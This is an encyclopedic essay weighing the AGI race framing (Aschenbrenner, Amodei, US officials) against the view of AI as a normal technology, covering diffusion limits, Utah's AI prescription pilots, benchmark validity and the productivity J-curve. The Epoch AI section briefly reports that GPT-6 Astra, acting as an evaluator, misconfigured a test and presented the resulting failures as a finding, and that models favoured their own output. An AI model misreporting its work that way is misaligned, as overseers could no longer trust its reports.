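# Normal-technology critiques of the AGI arms race

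## The race framing and the normal-technology alternative

Normal-technology critiques of the AGI arms race are arguments against treating advanced artificial intelligence as a contest that one country will win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The race framing is the belief that the first country to reach either one will gain a lasting and perhaps decisive advantage, and that policy should aim at getting there first. Many politicians, strategists and heads of AI companies hold this belief, especially in the United States. Its critics reply that AI is a powerful but normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that its effects will arrive only as fast as people, firms and governments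 change how they work. If they are right, a country gains fairly little by building the best model a few months before its rivals.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. People who expect rapid gains think AI will accelerate its own development so much that the history of earlier technologies will no longer be a useful guide. That view supports the race framing but does not entail it, and some who expect the fastest gains want to slow development for that reason.

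### The argument for racing

The race framing is a chain of four claims:

1. A frontier lead, meaning the time by which one country's or laboratory's best models are ahead of a rival's, tends to grow, because AI takes over the work of improving AI.
2. The leader can turn better models into economic and military power quickly.
3. Past a certain point, rivals cannot catch up.
4. A government should therefore race, deny its rivals the means of competing, and take the leading laboratories under its protection or control.

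Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out nearly the whole chain of argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, chiefly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. His argument rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and the better AI that results does it faster. Aschenbrenner thought this process could take a laboratory from roughly human-level systems to substantially superhuman ones in months if it went quickly. In his scenario, the state that controlled these systems would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could advance its military technology by a century in less than a decade.

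Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with technology that he put 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, since those years would contain decades of invention. He thought it would probably suffice even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This would be a decisive advantage in the strict sense, a lead large enough for one state to impose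 its will on all its rivals.

The analogy is weakest at the step from invention to power. The coalition had invented guided munitions and stealth aircraft, but its members had also spent years manufacturing them in quantity and training crews to use them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do the manufacturing too, so output might grow by tens of percent a year and the leader would overwhelm everyone else with materiel. He briefly granted that unknown "frictions" could slow this down, but held that a military advantage could be decisive without godlike technology. The normal-technology critique is largely an attempt to estimate those frictions.

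Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead was safe. He believed China could make good enough chips with an older manufacturing process and steal the rest from badly guarded laboratories. It could also build power plants faster than the United States, having added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole American grid had. His essay is urgent because he thought the United States could easily lose its lead before AI began improving itself, and that being months behind after that might mean staying behind for good.

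Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the government to lock down the laboratories within one to two years, keep the largest computing clusters on American soil, and get the companies to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his line that superintelligence would be the country's "most important national defense project". He also wanted nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. These usually include controls on chip exports, licences for developers, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify.

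The plan also relied on a large lead to allow time for safety work. The United States could spend six months making its systems trustworthy if it were two years ahead, but would have no time to spare if it were only two months ahead. Aschenbrenner dismissed an early treaty as unstable, because each side would gain too much by breaking it. He proposed that the United States first make its victory certain and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in exchange for accepting the nonproliferation regime.

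*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on a personal blog, rates the essay's forecasts about computing and energy well above those about politics, and notes that Washington loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security. It also observes that his case for a government takeover holds only if capabilities advance rapidly, the military stakes are decisive, and AI stays controllable.

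### The framing in Washington and at Anthropic in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, American leaders were repeating the conclusion of this argument, mostly without the mechanism. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters on September 13 when they asked whether the industry should slow down (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but called losing the American edge to China a national security threat. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he went further and argued that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In these remarks, all three men took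 it as obvious that a better model becomes national power, without explaining how.

Bessent's position allows for some cooperation. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he described a new dialogue with Beijing on "superintelligence", in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing models before release and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so an official who speaks of leading in it may mean chatbots and data centers as much as anything Aschenbrenner had in mind.

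In June, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if more computing power kept yielding more capable models for another year or two, the likely result was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He compared the coming upheaval in policy to the one nuclear weapons caused in geopolitics. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he argued for denying China chips. He reasoned that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period probably falls within those years, so there is no reason to help China during that time.

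Then in September, Amodei called for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

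But Amodei set a limit on slowing down. He argued that companies in democracies can give up only as much time as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would bring "grave danger" and could let Beijing dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, responds to this passage in *The Race to What*. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines the lead. One country may have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots in its factories, and either advantage matters militarily only if it gives one side a capability that the other cannot counter, that works at scale, and that outlasts the next model release. Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about how fast to go, but both treat a lead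 as time that the leader can use for caution. Bauschard's question about what a rival could do if that time ran out applies to both.

### What "normal" means

The main alternative to this way of thinking came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They classify AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses across the whole economy and leads to further inventions. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, with a course of its own that people can only welcome or dread.

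"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" in three senses. As a description, it means that present AI is a tool. As a prediction, it means that transformative effects will take decades, and that people and organizations will keep control throughout without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. As a prescription, it means that governments should treat AI as a tool they can govern, and prefer measures that work across many possible futures to measures that make sense only if superintelligence is near. A reader can accept one sense without the others. Someone may think that today's systems are tools and still doubt that the next ones will be, which is roughly the position of many who hold the rapid-gains view.

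The prediction depends on distinguishing invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the building of products and applications on top of them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which that use spreads, often with changes to organizations, norms and laws. A set of slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, uses AI-assisted coding as an example. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves. Much later, if habits and markets adapt, software might become so cheap that everyone has custom programs.

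A country that leads at the frontier of AI leads only in invention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, and that their argument for slow effects would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. They can therefore accept much of what Aschenbrenner predicts laboratories will build and still deny that the leading country would soon gain much power from it.

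Normal-technology critics also doubt that the race has a finish line. One common definition of AGI is a single system that can perform every economically valuable task. But when automation makes a task cheap, people move on to work that machines can't yet do, and the set of valuable tasks changes. Under that definition, the threshold for AGI moves further away as AI improves, so no country reaches it on a particular day.

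Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that all this is a worldview more than a proof. They describe what they regard as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A strategist could therefore agree about the median and still favor racing as insurance against a small chance that a rival gains a decisive advantage.

### The restatement of November 2026

Nineteen months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position as four theses in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. The first thesis is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society is transformed. The third is that existing institutions are a source of stability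 but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs many defenses against the risks of AI. Of these defenses, aligning the models (making them pursue what people intend) is only one, and the most neglected is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm, limit it and recover.

The same position appears on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. Kapoor and his co-authors put technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, at the top left. Many heads of AI companies belong there, and the three observe that so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing capabilities as the main way to stay safe. People at the bottom right treat present professions and rules as fixed and want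 technology to fit around them. The top right, for people who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously, is the thinly populated quadrant of the title.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a defender of the status quo replies only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reply but also ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations or redesigning the regulators. Amodei would agree with much of the diagnosis, since he complains at length in his June essay that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. But he concludes that society will meet powerful AI unprepared, whereas on the normal-technology view slow institutions are a large part of the reason powerful AI will not transform society overnight.

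The restatement keeps the 2025 essay's central claim that organizations and institutions set the pace. It also still favors resilience and doubts nonproliferation, arguing that highly capable models will remain widely available. But its four theses give no timescale, while Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier spoken of decades. The two had also stressed continuity, and now, with Bommasani, they call for "dramatic institutional change". They had rejected the idea of a fast takeoff and said they saw no need to envision a world beyond the one they described. All three now say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want regular tests to give early warning of it.

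The three take AI self-improvement seriously but do not necessarily expect it. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it has not. In their first test of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Amodei's report that AI already speeds up the building of its successors is compatible with this result, because much of AI development is engineering that is easy to check. The new interest in self-improvement is harder to reconcile with the 2025 essay. If diffusion determines AI's effects however fast the methods improve, faster progress inside the laboratories should not require an early warning. A warning would be needed only if much better AI might get around some of the bottlenecks, and by proposing the tests, the three treat that as a possibility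 worth checking.

### Where the two sides collide

The critics mainly dispute the claim that a lead quickly turns into power. If that takes decades, a rival who is months behind has time to copy the models and compete in using them, which also weakens the claim that nobody can catch up. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further, arguing that national power has depended more on spreading new technologies than on inventing them. If a lead doesn't bring quick and permanent power, the case for racing, denying others access and starting a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project loses most of its urgency.

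Defenders of the rapid-gains view dispute the assumption that AI brings power only after it has diffused. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" that AI research takes place inside a few companies, which can automate it without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. Another reply is that some uses of AI need very few adopters. Aschenbrenner had already suggested in *Situational Awareness* that the first superintelligences might be enough for a decisive advantage before anyone had deployed them broadly, for example by shutting down a rival's armed forces through hacking. A government that wanted to do this would need hardly anyone beyond its own military and intelligence services to adopt the technology.

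## The speed limits between a new capability and its widespread use

In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe separate speed limits on turning a method into a product, getting people and firms to use it, and adapting organizations and laws to it. Their case for slow effects therefore does not depend on any single obstacle. Some of the limits come from the harm that mistakes can cause, others from habit or unwritten knowledge. Better models would loosen some of them much more than others.

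### Products that have to be safe

Advances in AI methods usually make applications easier to build. Large language models made it almost trivial to write a translation program. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, given little more than the rules. If this trend continued to its end, an AGI could do any job immediately, and nobody would need to develop applications.

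Narayanan and Kapoor think the trend does not hold for tasks that developers cannot easily simulate and where errors can do serious harm. Self-driving cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and that driving produced better data for improving the software. But the process took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing beyond the last.

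The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* notes in reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If so, the two decades spent on self-driving cars mostly reflect how much data AI has needed to learn, and future systems may need far less. The objection is fair about learning, but it doesn't address testing. Serious accidents are rare, so showing that a new kind of driver seldom causes them takes a great many miles. Licensing authorities don't demand that proof from teenagers, but a fault in driving software affects every car that runs it, whereas a teenager's faults affect only one.

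Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. During testing, the tool was therefore partly repeating a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, which isn't available when a warning would be useful. Such errors in testing are hard to spot when a complex model draws on many kinds of data.

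Partly for this reason, institutions that make important decisions about people tend to stay with old methods. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as criminal risk and insurance risk. Most relied on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small set of hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Regulation reinforces this caution. The Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices in the United States, and the European Union's AI Act will impose strict duties on high-risk systems. Governments can also add limits after something goes wrong. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading may have played a part, American markets got new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading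 when prices move too fast.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Regulators can also loosen a limit step by step. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from the New York company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. The company says no other American state regulator had authorized this. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

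The company's plan has three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Who checks the AI | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or escalation | |

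To move to the next stage, the company has to meet safety targets, which include 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval.

Utah had begun a similar trial earlier in the year with an AI from Doctronic. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

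Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review. A 91% agreement rate would have fallen short of the target Nolla has to meet.

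Both sides of the larger argument can cite these pilots. Nolla could reach its lightest level of oversight after only 12 weeks, which is quick for medicine. But its permission covers only acne, in one state, and the company picked acne because doctors understand it well and the risks are low. More dangerous treatments would presumably need longer trials, and other states would have to make their own decisions. Whether widespread use takes years or decades depends largely on how far regulators let one successful trial count toward the next.

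### Reliability, tacit knowledge and habit

Ordinary office work has no equivalent of a drug regulator, but AI still has to do it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for cases in which a system can do a task but fails too often to be useful on its own. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. That may be good enough for a first draft that someone will read, but it is a poor rate for booking travel with a customer's money.

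Firms also depend on tacit knowledge that employees have never written down, such as which customers get exceptions to a rule and why. Because a model cannot learn this from documents, developers have to test and improve their products separately in each industry, and for complex work sometimes in each company. Privacy rules and trade secrets often prevent one firm's experience from helping another. A general model also needs ordinary software around it. Social media recommendation systems use machine learning, but the hand-written code around their models can run to about a million lines. Writing this code looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025, since AI can now write much of it.

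Habits also change slowly. A company can release a free product to everyone at once, but people still need time to fit it into their work and learn which mistakes to watch for. The largest gains may come only after firms reorganize, as factory owners found with electric motors.

Some valuable knowledge doesn't exist yet. To find out whether a drug or an economic policy works, somebody has to try it on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may run such experiments. The AI Futures Project answers that a more data-efficient AI might learn a lot more from existing evidence, including the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day. That could reduce the number of experiments needed, but a regulator deciding on a new drug would probably still ask for a trial.

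### Why a high benchmark score can mislead

A laboratory usually demonstrates a new model's abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known ways of grading the answers. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers mean it to measure. Benchmarks often lack it when people treat them as measures of usefulness, because benchmark makers need tasks they can grade and so tend to leave out the work that matters most. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well, and tests less of the rest of a lawyer's job. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a correct answer. Preparing a court filing is harder to grade because it involves judgment about strategy, on which good lawyers disagree, but automating it would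 change the profession far more.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only sure way to measure an application's usefulness is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has done something close to this with its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against a rubric listing what they would require of a human employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

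In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness if a firm hopes to use AI to check AI.

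Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but they differ by 17 points on real work. This is good evidence for the point about construct validity, that two models that look equal on benchmarks can differ a lot in how useful they are to an employer.

A score of 65% or 82% does not mean that AI can take over that share of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that every output in the October round, where the best average was 65%, would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models'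 abilities. A person who knows the subject has to catch such mistakes, and the time this takes reduces the savings.

But the same experiment shows that the delay can be short once a model is good enough. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Performance on paid work is also rising fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though most of the projects were still beyond it.

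In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the new model "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. In his view, the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than the simple errors and invented facts of the past. They may also be harder for employers to guard against.

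### Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading any faster than past technologies did. They discuss an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most people used it only occasionally, so it accounted for just 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The survey's estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive.

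The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the PC reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive and that their owners may have used them for many more hours, so by some measures AI may have spread more slowly. They give no figure for hours of PC use, so this remains a conjecture. The point about price also helps their opponents, since a low price would explain why AI spread quickly, not show that it spread slowly.

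In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over about two centuries. The average lag between invention and adoption in a country was 45 years, but it was shorter for newer technologies. Long delays are normal, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but they have been getting shorter, which counts against their doubt that diffusion has sped up. However, Comin and Hobijn measured when a technology arrived in a country, and an online chatbot can arrive almost everywhere at once when people have barely begun to reorganize work around it.

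Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If hours of AI use at work had only doubled since August 2024, the survey's range would now be 1% to 7%. The true figure could be well above that, because AI agents can work unattended for hours, so a measure based on workers' time will increasingly undercount what AI does.

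### People who bypass their institutions

The AI Futures Project thinks the focus on hospitals and courts is misplaced, because they are the most cautious adopters and the boldest ones will set the pace. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital's medical director had to hold long meetings, pay a large sum, hire specialists and train the staff. But a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type the plan into a chatbot. One of the essay's contributors, a physician in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly.

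The AI Futures Project supports the argument with figures from 2025 or earlier:

- Doctors: one study found that 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.
- Lawyers: a 2024 study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a single year.
- Programmers: 62% of those in a survey by the website Stack Overflow already used AI to help them code, and another 14% planned to soon. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put AI's share of the company's code at 30%.
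- Government employees: 51% of those in one survey used AI daily or several times a week.

The AI Futures Project called these numbers "the lowest they will ever be". It also doubts that people wait for AI to become safe before using it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and millions of people were soon relying on it for facts again.

These figures show that the list of 50 prediction tools was a poor guide to how language models would spread. Professionals adopted chatbots without waiting for their employers, sometimes against company policy. But like the 40% in the August 2024 survey, the figures for doctors and lawyers count everyone who uses AI and don't measure how much of their work it does. The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a bad measure of importance, because one short session could settle a major decision. Its example is the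 April 2025 tariffs. US officials are suspected of taking the tariff formula from a chatbot, which the government denies.

A doctor who consults a chatbot also remains responsible for the patient and can ignore bad advice, so nobody had to approve the practice. Utah had to give permission only when an AI was going to issue prescriptions itself. Individuals can bypass institutions much more easily when AI assists them than when it replaces them, and most of the speed limits apply to replacement.

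### Which measure of adoption matters between countries

The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to national advantage, because the uses that spread fastest, those that bypass institutions, are also the hardest for a leading country to keep to itself. A doctor who doesn't need a hospital's approval to consult a chatbot can do so in any country where a capable model is available, even if that model is foreign or not the best.

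Hours of use are more informative because they come closer to measuring how much work AI does. The share of work that organizations hand over to AI without checking every result would be an even better measure. As long as a person has to check everything, the number of qualified people in a country limits its output. Epoch AI's results suggest that research organizations can hand over only a few narrow tasks so far.

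Averages for a whole economy can still miss advantages in particular sectors. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited number of sectors where the best models bring a high return, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. If they are right, a country could gain a real advantage in those fields while most of its workers hardly used AI, and the same goes for laboratories and armed forces. But the best model scores just 12% on their own benchmark, which is built around such fields, so this advantage may also take time to appear. A government that wants to know whether it is pulling ahead of a rival should compare how much chip design or cyber defense each country delegates to AI, and give less weight to how many of its citizens have tried a chatbot.

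## The productivity J-curve and the case against a quick advantage

A firm that adopts AI usually has to spend time and money changing how it works before its output rises. Official statistics do not count these changes as investment, so measured productivity stalls or falls at first, then rises once the changes start to increase output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Normal-technology critics use it, and especially the history of electric power, to argue that a country with the best AI models could not soon turn them into a decisive advantage. But a delay alone doesn't prove this, because a delay that affects every country equally leaves the leader just as far ahead.

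### How uncounted investment bends the curve

In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson explains intangible capital, which includes trained staff, new procedures and better organization, by comparing it to an office building. If a company pays a team to put up the building, national accounts record it as output, because it is capital that will help produce things in later years. The company also gains something of lasting value if it pays the same team to redesign its departments around AI, but the accounts record only the expense.

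The missing investment distorts total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth not explained by growth in measured labor and capital. While firms build intangible capital, the statistics include the cost but not the capital produced, so productivity looks too low. Once the capital is in use, the statistics include the goods it helps make but omit it from the inputs, so productivity looks too high.

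Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a growth-accounting model of this effect. A simplified version starts with measured output Y, ordinary capital K and labor L. Each unit of capital earns r, each unit of labor earns w, and g( ) stands for a yearly growth rate. Measured growth in total factor productivity, S, is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor:

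S = g(Y) − (rK/Y) × g(K) − (wL/Y) × g(L)

Now add intangible capital U, each unit of which earns ρ a year, and the unmeasured investment I that builds it, at a constant price φ. The economy's total output is Y + φI, and it produces this from all three inputs with true productivity A:

Y + φI = A × F(K, L, U)

If each input earns what it adds to output, growth in total output equals growth in A plus the contributions of K, L and U. Moving the unmeasured investment to the other side and dividing by Y gives:

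S = (1 + φI/Y) × g(A) + (ρU/Y) × g(U) − (φI/Y) × g(I)

The last term produces the early dip, because fast growth in unmeasured investment lowers measured productivity growth. The middle term raises it as intangible capital accumulates. When firms finish reorganizing and cut their investment, g(I) turns negative, so the last term also raises measured growth.

In a hypothetical economy, labor, machines and true productivity never change. The economy produces 100 units a year and begins to reorganize in year 1. Each unit it spends on reorganizing creates one unit of intangible capital, which adds 0.25 units to output in every later year.

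| Year | Intangible capital at start | Total output | Spent on reorganizing | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| 2 | 4 | 101 | 8 | 93 |
| 3 | 12 | 103 | 8 | 95 |
| 4 | 20 | 105 | 4 | 101 |
| 5 | 24 | 106 | 0 | 106 |

Measured inputs are constant, so measured productivity changes by the same percentage as measured output. It falls by 7% in two years and then climbs to 6% above its starting point, although true productivity stays constant throughout. Between years 3 and 4, measured productivity grows by 6.3%, of which about 2.1 points come from the eight new units of intangible capital and 4.2 points from the cut in reorganization spending.

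Part of this dip comes from a flaw in the statistics. An analyst who saw only the last column in year 2 would think the economy was becoming less efficient, when it was building up useful capital. But part of the delay is real, because a reorganization is not something people can consume or an army can fight with, so the goods available to them fall. If measured output stays at 106, the economy does not make up for the lost goods until year 7.

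Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that U.S. total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it counted the intangible investment connected with computer hardware and software. Computers had been in offices for decades by then. Syverson notes that official figures can understate productivity for well over a decade, so weak figures are poor evidence that a new technology is failing.

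### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

The usual historical example of such a delay is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network. Yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's finding that the gains did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central station.

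A steam-powered factory was built around one large engine, which turned long shafts connected by belts to machines on several floors. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how industry moved from this arrangement to electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive saved energy, but Devine thinks the greater output factories got from the same capital and labor mattered more.

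Factories at first used electricity without changing much else. In a system called group drive, an electric motor turned a section of shafting that powered a group of related machines. Owners often added these motors to the equipment they already had. David and Wright (2003) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that the large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts to support, factories could have lighter walls and a single story. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, so workers moved things back and forth less. A factory could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

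Most owners had good reasons to wait. Demolishing a working steam plant to save some energy made little financial sense, and cheap power was not widely available until 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities cut their rates sharply in real terms. Besides better generators, those utilities needed political changes that freed them from regulation by individual towns before they could attract investors and build regional networks.

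Firms then built many new factories in the favorable investment climate of the 1920s. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but now grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few exceptional industries cannot explain the increase.

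Changes in the labor market and government policy also contributed to the 1920s boom. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year came to the United States. The war and then new laws ended this mass immigration, and the real hourly wages of industrial workers after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. David and Wright argue that electrification and these labor changes reinforced each other, because a fast electrified plant was vulnerable to disruption and benefited from reliable, experienced workers. This makes it hard to tell from this case how long a technology takes to raise productivity by itself.

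*Powering Up Productivity* casts doubt on the delay itself. It uses county-level data on American industries from 1890 to 1940 to compare places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants, and industries that used more or less energy before electrification. It finds that electricity raised output per worker rapidly and for a long time, and that reorganization followed quickly. Its measure differs from David's, since output per worker also rises when firms buy more machines. Even so, it suggests that much of the national delay came from waiting for cheap power. That would weaken the analogy with AI, because a data center can supply a new model to customers around the world on the day of its release.

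In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou looked at electricity in American, British, French, German and Japanese manufacturing and found no general productivity bonus. So even late gains are not certain. David himself held that a new technology could have disappointing effects for a long time, partly because firms spend money on methods that turn out to be dead ends.

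The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that American total factor productivity grew by only 0.11% a year from 1988 to 1996. He called himself a cautious optimist and expected a strong recovery, provided firms coordinated new technology with new forms of organization and training. The boom of 1995 to 2004, when labor productivity grew by almost 3% a year, supported his forecast for a while, but growth in the 2010s was half that rate.

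### Early losses in American factories that adopted AI

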